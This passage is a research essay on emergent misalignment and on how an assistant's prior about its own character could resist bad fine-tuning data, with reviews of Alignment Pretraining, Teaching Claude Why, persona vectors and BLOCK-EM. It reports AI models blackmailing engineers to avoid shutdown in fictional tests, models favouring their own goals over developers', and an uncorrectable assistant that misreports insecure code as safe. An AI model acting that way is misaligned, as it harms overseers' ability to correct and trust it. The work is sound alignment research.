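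Developers decide some of the Assistant's other traits. Before Anthropic chose the name Claude, the Assistant had no name for a model to discover. A specification of the Assistant's character can therefore help create the character it describes.

*The Artificial Self*, a longer work that the essay recommends, argues that a model's self-image causes some of its behavior. In its experiments, telling an AI what to identify with, such as a single conversation or a whole family of models, could change its actions as much as giving it different goals. It also argues that many different self-images are probably stable once a model has adopted them.

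Suppose a model expects to misbehave in a share q of its conversations and acts on that expectation. It will then misbehave in that share, so its forecast will be correct whether q is 0 or 1. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes a similar loop, in which a model's outputs affect its environment and so connect its predictions to their own consequences. In a loop like this, accuracy is no reason to prefer a bad self-model to a good one, so developers are free to choose the good one as the prior.

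A good reply to this argument is that training data are still a model's main evidence about what it is. Feedback from the world gives a model strong evidence that it is an AI assistant rather than a president, but little evidence about whether it is honest, since a Python interpreter runs malicious code just as it runs safe code. The essay itself accepts that "anything goes" in some directions. A model's evidence about its moral character comes mostly from what it has read about assistants and the replies it has learned to give. A model fine-tuned on insecure code does write insecure code, and it would be mistaken if it believed it didn't.

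The reply is convincing for behavior that training has settled. But the insecure programs leave the model's medical advice largely open, and how the model generalizes from them partly determines how good that advice will be. It is therefore reasonable for an assistant's prior to be accurate where training has settled its behavior, and elsewhere to assume the character its developers intended unless there is real evidence against it.

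A comment below the essay adds that the model's beliefs can differ from the persona's. A model could know a lot about villains while assigning a very low probability to the Assistant being one. Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use role-play vocabulary in different and potentially contradictory ways, so I will specify that the prior that matters here is the model's own prior over the characters its default replies might express.

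### Strong confidence in good character

Starting out almost certain that the Assistant is good, the most obvious protection, works badly against repeated evidence. In the three-hypothesis example, two bad acts were enough to make a good character very improbable. Even if the prior odds of a broad fault were 1 to a million, four independent bad acts would make it more probable than a good character. For a good character to remain more probable after 6,000 independent bad acts, the prior odds of a broad fault would have to be 1 to a number with more than 11,000 digits.

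Confidence in good character also leaves the ratio between broad and narrow faults unchanged, so it only delays the broad fault's rise to 9.1%.

When a prior and the data conflict this sharply, the usual statistical model, in which both follow a normal distribution, produces a compromise. If a learner expects a badness of 0, observes 10 and trusts both equally, it settles on 5, which fits neither. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews models that avoid this by using heavy-tailed distributions, which allow for occasional extreme values. As the conflict grows, these models increasingly reject either the prior or the data.

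Which source the learner rejects depends on which distribution has the heavy tail. The table gives the learner's final estimate when both distributions are normal with variance 1, and when one is replaced by a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve.

| Observed badness | Both normal | Heavy tail on the observation's error | Heavy tail on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
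| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

If the error distribution has the heavy tail, the more extreme act changes the estimate less, because the learner treats it as a fluke. If the prior has the heavy tail, the learner drops its prior almost completely. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials, so that results from earlier trials lose influence when they turn out to be irrelevant. They note that the usual light-tailed priors "may be called 'dogmatic'".

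An assistant that should keep its character through a strange dataset needs the first arrangement, and the heavy-tailed error has to be one that the whole dataset shares. If each example has its own independent error instead, thousands of examples that agree will still overwhelm the prior.

### A low shared fraction

An assistant could instead assume that conduct in one domain reveals little about conduct in others. In the hierarchical model, this means a low shared fraction, ρ. When ρ falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the most a learner can carry over from a single domain falls from a quarter of the shift to a twentieth.

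But ρ limits the spread of good behavior just as strictly, and developers depend on that spread because they can't foresee every situation an assistant will meet. Suppose they want an assistant to carry over four-fifths of the honesty it learns in training to domains that training didn't cover. Even with unlimited examples in each domain, they would need 12 training domains if ρ is 0.25 and 76 if ρ is 0.05.

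The correct value of ρ for assistants is also unclear. Measuring how consistent they are wouldn't settle the question, because their consistency partly results from how far they generalize.

### More weight on narrow faults

A prior can treat faults differently from good conduct. Under one such prior, a good character behaves well in every situation, but nearly all faults are limited to the situations where they appear. This prior keeps bad behavior from generalizing but still lets good behavior generalize.

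It can still detect a broad fault from bad acts in several domains. The table gives the probability of a broad fault after many bad acts in each of one, two or three domains, assuming as before that narrow faults are independent and each has a prior probability of 1%.

| Domains with bad acts | Broad fault starts at 1 in 1,000 | Broad fault starts at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
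| 2 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

Making the broad fault a hundred times less probable delays its detection by only one domain. That delay does little harm compared with a low ρ. But the calculation assumes that narrow faults are independent. If one careless contractor wrote both the bad code and the bad medical advice, the two domains would provide little more evidence than one.

An assistant with this prior also accepts that it has a fault in the original domain. If it concludes that the fault is confined to code, it will expect to keep writing insecure code.

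### Lapses and shared excuses

The last option is to allow that a good character sometimes produces bad examples, through a lapse or because of something external. How well this works depends on whether each example needs its own excuse or one excuse can explain them all.

If a good character's lapses are independent, expecting more of them only delays the learner's conclusion that the character is bad. Suppose a good character behaves badly 10% of the time instead of 1%. Each bad act then favors a bad character by 9 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. If the prior odds of a bad character are 1 to 1,000, it takes four bad acts instead of two to make the bad character more probable. Even if good characters behaved badly half the time, 12 bad acts would be enough.

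A single excuse for the whole dataset sets a permanent limit. Let e be the prior probability, given a good character, that such an excuse exists. The probability of the data D is then

P(D | good) = e × P(D | good, excuse) + (1 − e) × P(D | good, no excuse)

If the excuse predicts the data as well as a bad character does, the first term alone equals e × P(D | bad). The total can't be smaller than that, so

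P(D | bad) / P(D | good) ≤ 1 / e

With e = 0.01, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 100, however many examples there are. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for a bad character can therefore rise to at most 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

| Bad acts seen | Bad character, no allowance | Bad character, independent lapses | Bad character, shared excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 89% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
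| 3 | 99.9% | 42% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 9.1% |
| 6,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.1% |

After one bad act, the learner that allows for lapses updates less toward a bad character than the learner with a shared excuse. After three, it has moved much of the way toward concluding that the character is bad, while the learner with a shared excuse has almost stopped updating.

The limit holds only if the excuse predicts the data at least as well as a bad character does. If each bad act were 85% probable under the excuse and 90% probable under a bad character, the maximum ratio would grow by about 6% with every example. After 100 examples it would be about 30,000 instead of 100.

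An excuse can also predict the data better than bad character does. If somebody deliberately collected bad replies, every reply in the dataset will be bad, but even a bad character behaves well 10% of the time. With the same prior of 0.01 for this excuse, 44 bad examples in a row would slightly favor a good character. The datasets that cause emergent misalignment are often this uniform, so a learner that took into account how researchers build datasets might treat them as weaker evidence of bad character as they grew.

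Inoculation prompting puts this kind of excuse in the prompt. A suitable prior would let the model consider such an excuse even when the prompt doesn't include one.

### Excuses as auxiliary hypotheses

Philosophers of science have long known that evidence never tests a belief alone. In 1845, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune a year later. The planet's existence was an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that connects a central belief to observations. When the observations don't fit, people can revise the auxiliary hypothesis and keep the central belief.

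The psychologist Samuel Gershman applies Bayes' rule to this division of blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula that he credits to Strevens. For an assistant, let h be the central belief that its character is good, and let a be the assumption that the training examples show how it behaves of its own accord. If the data d rule out h and a together, and fit every other combination perfectly, then

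P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

With P(h) = 0.999 and P(a | h) = 0.99, the shared excuse again keeps the belief in good character from falling below 90.9%. With P(h) = 0.5 and the same P(a | h), the belief can fall to 1%. Strong confidence in good character and an allowance for excuses are therefore each of little use alone, but together they keep the belief high no matter how much evidence comes from one dataset.

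The formula requires excuses that make the data almost certain. Gershman argues that people tend to favor such explanations and expect a few causes, each with reliable effects. In one study he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A learner with this tendency would look for one cause behind a bad dataset before treating it as thousands of separate lapses.

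People can also adjust for outside causes they know about. In an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues (2018), which Gershman reviews, participants chose between two mines that produced gold or rocks. Some participants knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold, but nobody knew when this happened. Participants learned more from rocks when the tycoon was the one interfering, since he could not have put them there, as Bayes' rule requires. An assistant that knew attackers sometimes plant bad examples should likewise give bad examples less weight, without discounting good ones.

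People seem to protect their belief in each other's goodness too. In other studies that Gershman reviews, they attributed good behavior to a person's "true self" and bad behavior to a more superficial one, even if they had a low opinion of people in general. He suggests that people may be making excuses for the person, such as a recent death in the family, but notes that researchers had not tested this directly. A model could pick up this habit from human writing, along with the opposite habit of condemning someone for a single immoral act.

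### Latent causes

An assistant also has to decide when a new batch of data needs a separate explanation. Research on animal memory offers a detailed model of this decision. If a rat hears a tone followed by a shock several times, it learns to freeze at the tone. Playing the tone repeatedly without the shock, a procedure called extinction, stops the freezing, but the fear often returns weeks later.

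Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, explain this by supposing that animals sort their experience by hidden, or latent, causes. A sudden end to the shocks suggests that a new cause is at work. The animal learns about the new cause and leaves what it knew about the old one unchanged. In their model, the prior weight of an old cause is the sum of

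1 / (time since the trial)

over all the trials that the animal attributes to it, while a new cause has a fixed weight α. Ten trials, one step apart, give the old cause a weight of about 2.9. If α is 0.1, the prior probability of a new cause is about 3%. An observation that fits a new cause 10 times better raises this to 25%, so the animal mostly revises what it believes about the old cause. An observation that fits 1,000 times better raises it to 97%, and the old belief survives almost intact.

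The model implies that gradual change should alter an old memory more than abrupt change does. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats. One group received five more shocks during 24 tones, at longer and longer intervals. Another received five shocks at shorter and shorter intervals, and a third received none. Two days later, after a reminder shock session, the gradual group froze for 32% of the tone, compared with 54% for the group without shocks and 56% for the reversed group. The last two groups froze about equally despite receiving different numbers of shocks, so the order of the shocks seems to have mattered more than their number. *Corrigendum* (2021) corrected a companion experiment that had included one rat by mistake, but did not withdraw this conclusion.

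*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports a way of erasing memories in animals that several versions of latent-cause theory fail to explain. But the theory doesn't have to be right about animal memory to serve as a design for an assistant's prior.

An assistant that learned this way would attribute a sudden flood of insecure code to something unusual about the dataset and keep its view of its own character. Current models evidently don't do this reliably, since abrupt fine-tuning on such code can change their behavior in every domain. The theory also predicts two weaknesses in the design. Bad examples that arrived gradually would never be surprising enough to suggest a new cause, so the assistant would include them in its view of itself. It would also retain whatever it had learned about a separate cause, which could affect its behavior again in the same circumstances.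 Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in inoculated models, which misbehaved again when given the original instruction.

### When excuses hide a real fault

Le Verrier later used the reasoning that had led him to Neptune to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Gershman points out that Bayes' rule has no special category for ad hoc hypotheses. They are hypotheses with low priors that predict the data well, and both Neptune and Vulcan fit that description.

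The prior probability of an excuse therefore has to be low enough for real faults to show. Suppose an assistant has a bad character, and its developers train it on several datasets that reveal this, each in a different domain. If each dataset has its own independent excuse with probability 0.01, two datasets raise the odds of a bad character from 1:1,000 to 10:1. If each excuse has probability 0.5, a dataset can at most double the odds, so a bad character becomes more probable than a good one only after ten datasets.

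An excuse that covers every dataset is worse. An assistant that assigned a probability of 0.01 to all evidence of its faults coming from tests could never raise its odds of having a bad character by more than a factor of 100, even if it misbehaved in every domain for years. To remain correctable, it needs excuses that apply to particular circumstances and make predictions. For example, if the bad code came from a faulty filter, the assistant should write good code once developers have repaired the filter and retrained the assistant. If the code is still bad, the excuse should lose most of its probability.

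An assistant that believes without evidence that it is good might behave better where its self-model guides its behavior. But the belief would do harm where training had already ingrained a bad habit. For example, an assistant trained into writing insecure code would keep doing so while sincerely telling users that the code was safe, and developers who asked it about its faults would not learn of the problem.

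## Can training give models priors that resist overgeneralization?

Developers shape a model's prior indirectly, by choosing what it trains on, and then infer from its behavior what it has come to expect of the Assistant. This makes it easy to mistake good default behavior for a resistant prior. Suppose one model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time and another never does, but both reach 40% after fine-tuning on the same bad advice. The second model behaved better before fine-tuning but was no harder to corrupt. To demonstrate resistance, researchers have to apply the method they are testing, then train the model on new bad examples and compare it with an untreated model that learned the bad task equally well.

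### AI role models in pre-training

Marks and colleagues recommend putting good AI role models into training data, because a model can learn about the Assistant from descriptions as well as from its own replies. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

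Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, it could make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in some questions but not in others.

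| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good role models had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. The effect of the bad ones is harder to interpret. A model choosing at random between two actions would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had only weak expectations about how AIs behave.

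All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Under a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model whose pre-training included good role models made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Further fine-tuning on harmless programming and multiple-choice questions did not erase the difference. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pre-training achieved most of the benefit, so developers may not need to restart pre-training to get it.

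But pre-training on good role models did not protect against bad examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset. For example, the model pre-trained on good role models recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four kinds of pre-training was consistently better than the others.

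A Bayesian learner could behave the same way. In the three-hypothesis example, a stronger belief in good character only delayed the effect of bad examples, because how far the bad behavior spread depended on the ratio of broad faults to narrow ones. A story about an AI that makes the right choice in a crisis provides little information about that ratio. Documents meant to change it might describe assistants that picked up one bad habit from faulty data but remained decent otherwise. Tice and colleagues suggest looking for ways to do something like inoculation prompting during pre-training, which would have a similar aim.

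### Training Claude on reasons

Anthropic has worked on the same problem at a later stage of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. In these tests, the model works on its own with software tools and can act unethically to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown.

They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. In an unfamiliar situation, the models relied on what they had learned about AIs in pre-training, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior depended on the name.

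The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down opportunities to misbehave much like those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an instruction to take ethics and transparency seriously, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts behaved the same way but was more likely to explain its values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

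A very different dataset worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas but is never tempted itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. On a separate automated audit, the advice data also produced better results than direct training did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

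Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The documents and stories change what a model expects of AIs in general, including those with other names, whereas the advice gives it evidence about the Assistant's own values.

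The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to later training on bad examples. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it.

### Character training before bad examples

*Context Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports a direct test of resistance to overgeneralization in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Versions of both models had already been through character training for 11 personas, including good, humorous, poetic and sarcastic ones. Each persona had a constitution that listed traits and paired them with varied questions. The models learned to prefer answers that fit the traits, then trained on their own reflections about them. The experiment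 fine-tuned both the character-trained and the original models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

Afterwards, the original Qwen gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. The versions with character training did so 4.4% to 6.0% of the time, so every persona seemed to help, even one that took "quiet pleasure in causing harm" (6.0%).

The malicious persona did not appear to make things worse, as it should have if a strong belief in good character had protected the models. The judge may have missed some of this persona's misbehavior, since its constitution called for subtle harm. But the mathematical and poetic personas also helped, and they had little to do with ethics. Perhaps practicing any character in many situations makes it harder to displace. A simpler possibility is that any extra fine-tuning makes a model slower to change. A model that learned less of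 the bad advice would misbehave less elsewhere, whatever its prior. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no control group with the same amount of unrelated training.

The results were less uniform for Llama. Most personas helped, but after the bad advice, the sarcastic one had an average alignment score of 65.9 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for the original model. A Bayesian learner could behave this way. A sarcastic character is likely to give absurdly bad advice, so the examples would confirm the persona. But the same persona protected Qwen, and that argument doesn't explain the difference.

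The post also describes new constitutions written to prevent overgeneralization. They covered skills such as telling role-play from sincere advice, and included questions like "Does narrow finetuning change your goals?" This comes closer than the other methods to teaching a model that bad data may have an innocent explanation. Combining these skills with traits of good character gave the lowest rate, 3.8%, but that was only about nine of 240 answers, from the best of four designs. The skills alone gave 7.9%, slightly worse than no character training.

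### Defenses during fine-tuning

Other methods act while a model is learning from the bad examples. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a model answer questions with instructions to show a trait, such as malice, and with instructions to avoid it. The difference between its average internal activity in the two cases is the trait's persona vector. In preventative steering, they added the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

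Adding a malice vector during training to prevent malice follows the same logic as inoculation prompting, with the vector taking the place of the prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that steering toward the trait limited the change in character in two small models and damaged general ability less than subtracting the vector after training.

Preventative steering changes what a model learns from one dataset while the vector is applied. It does not obviously give the model a different prior, and there is little reason to expect it to protect against a second dataset once the vector is removed.

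Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need such defenses. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a customer can end up with a broadly misaligned model even if the danger is hard to see in the training data. They compared preventative steering, a KL penalty, a penalty on changes to the model's internal activity, and mixing in harmless examples. Specially selected harmless examples worked best overall. Because these examples only add evidence, they too can work without changing the model's prior.

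*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to changing the prior. It identifies internal features that contribute to emergent misalignment and restricts them during fine-tuning, which makes a broadly bad character harder to learn. Across six domains, the method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at its intended task. With prolonged training, though, the misalignment came back, apparently through features or layers that the method had not restricted.

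Each of these defenses was tested against bad training examples only while it was switched on. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model can leave the defense off, so a resistant prior in the model itself would be more valuable. A test of such a prior would also have to include prompts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that a misaligned model, even after further training on helpful and harmless conversations, could behave well on the usual questions but still be misaligned when a prompt resembled the original data.

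### Why might bad behavior spread further than good?

Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs was enough to make GPT-4o praise Nazis. In the hierarchical model, a learner carries over the same fraction of a departure whether it is good or bad, so a supporter of that model has to explain why good character would spread less than bad character.

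Part of the contrast comes from how people judge the results. If a model behaves badly in 20% of its answers outside the training domain, researchers say misalignment has spread broadly. They say alignment training has generalized poorly if the model behaves well in 80% of new situations, even though the rate of good behavior is the same. One serious lapse is enough to make an assistant unsafe, so a safe assistant has to behave well nearly everywhere.

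A learner's starting expectations also matter, because it responds to the difference between what it observes and what it expected. A well-trained assistant already expects to behave well. Suppose behavior is scored from 0 (flawless) to 10 (worst possible), and a learner applies a quarter of any difference between observed and expected scores to other domains. The table shows how its expectations in those domains change after many examples in one domain.

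| Expected badness before the examples | Change after bad examples (9) | Change after flawless examples (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a well-behaved assistant) | +2.0 | −0.25 |
| 6 (an AI from fiction) | +0.75 | −1.5 |

The same rule moves the well-behaved assistant eight times as far after bad examples as after good ones. For a learner that expects AIs to behave badly, good examples have the larger effect. Tice and colleagues found this pattern in pre-training, where documents about good AIs lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points and a similar number of documents about bad AIs raised them by only 6. The ordinary model's choices were close to random, so this evidence is only suggestive.

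The first transcripts in *Teaching Claude Why* may also have had so little effect because they contained few surprises. The team had kept only those in which the assistant behaved well, and Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most such situations. Kutasov and colleagues note that good replies reduced misalignment more when the training prompt included an instruction to be ruthless. Good behavior despite that instruction is more surprising and is stronger evidence of good character.

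However, surprise cannot explain cases where training has clearly changed a good habit in one context but not in others. That requires the learner to have different priors about faults and virtues. Suppose that 45% of characters are good everywhere, 45% are hypocrites who behave well in ordinary conversation but badly under pressure, and 10% are bad everywhere. A character that gives bad advice in ordinary conversation must be bad everywhere, so the learner should expect it to behave badly under pressure too. A character that gives good advice could be good or a hypocrite, so the chance that it will behave well under pressure rises only from 45% to 50%. The learner applies Bayes' rule in the same way to both, but bad behavior generalizes completely and good behavior hardly at all.

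People give one theft more weight than one honest act for a similar reason. This also fits a model that has read many stories about AIs that seem helpful until someone tries to shut them down. Both a good AI and a hypocritical one would give good replies in a chat. Explaining why blackmail is wrong, or helping a user through a difficult dilemma, may be better evidence of consistent values, which would help explain why those datasets worked. But a hypocritical AI can explain ethics too, and the rewritten replies may have worked better just because they gave the model more detailed behavior to imitate.

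This asymmetry does not always hold. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to counter ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had optimized for several benchmarks at once, and that variety should help good behavior spread, as it does bad behavior. Bad behavior also often does not spread. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not reliably become misaligned.

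A fair comparison would start with a model that behaves well about half the time, train one copy on good replies and another on bad replies to the same prompts, and measure how far each change generalizes. Domingues and colleagues came close to this design by using paired datasets of good and bad answers, but their models already behaved well, so the good answers could improve them only a little.
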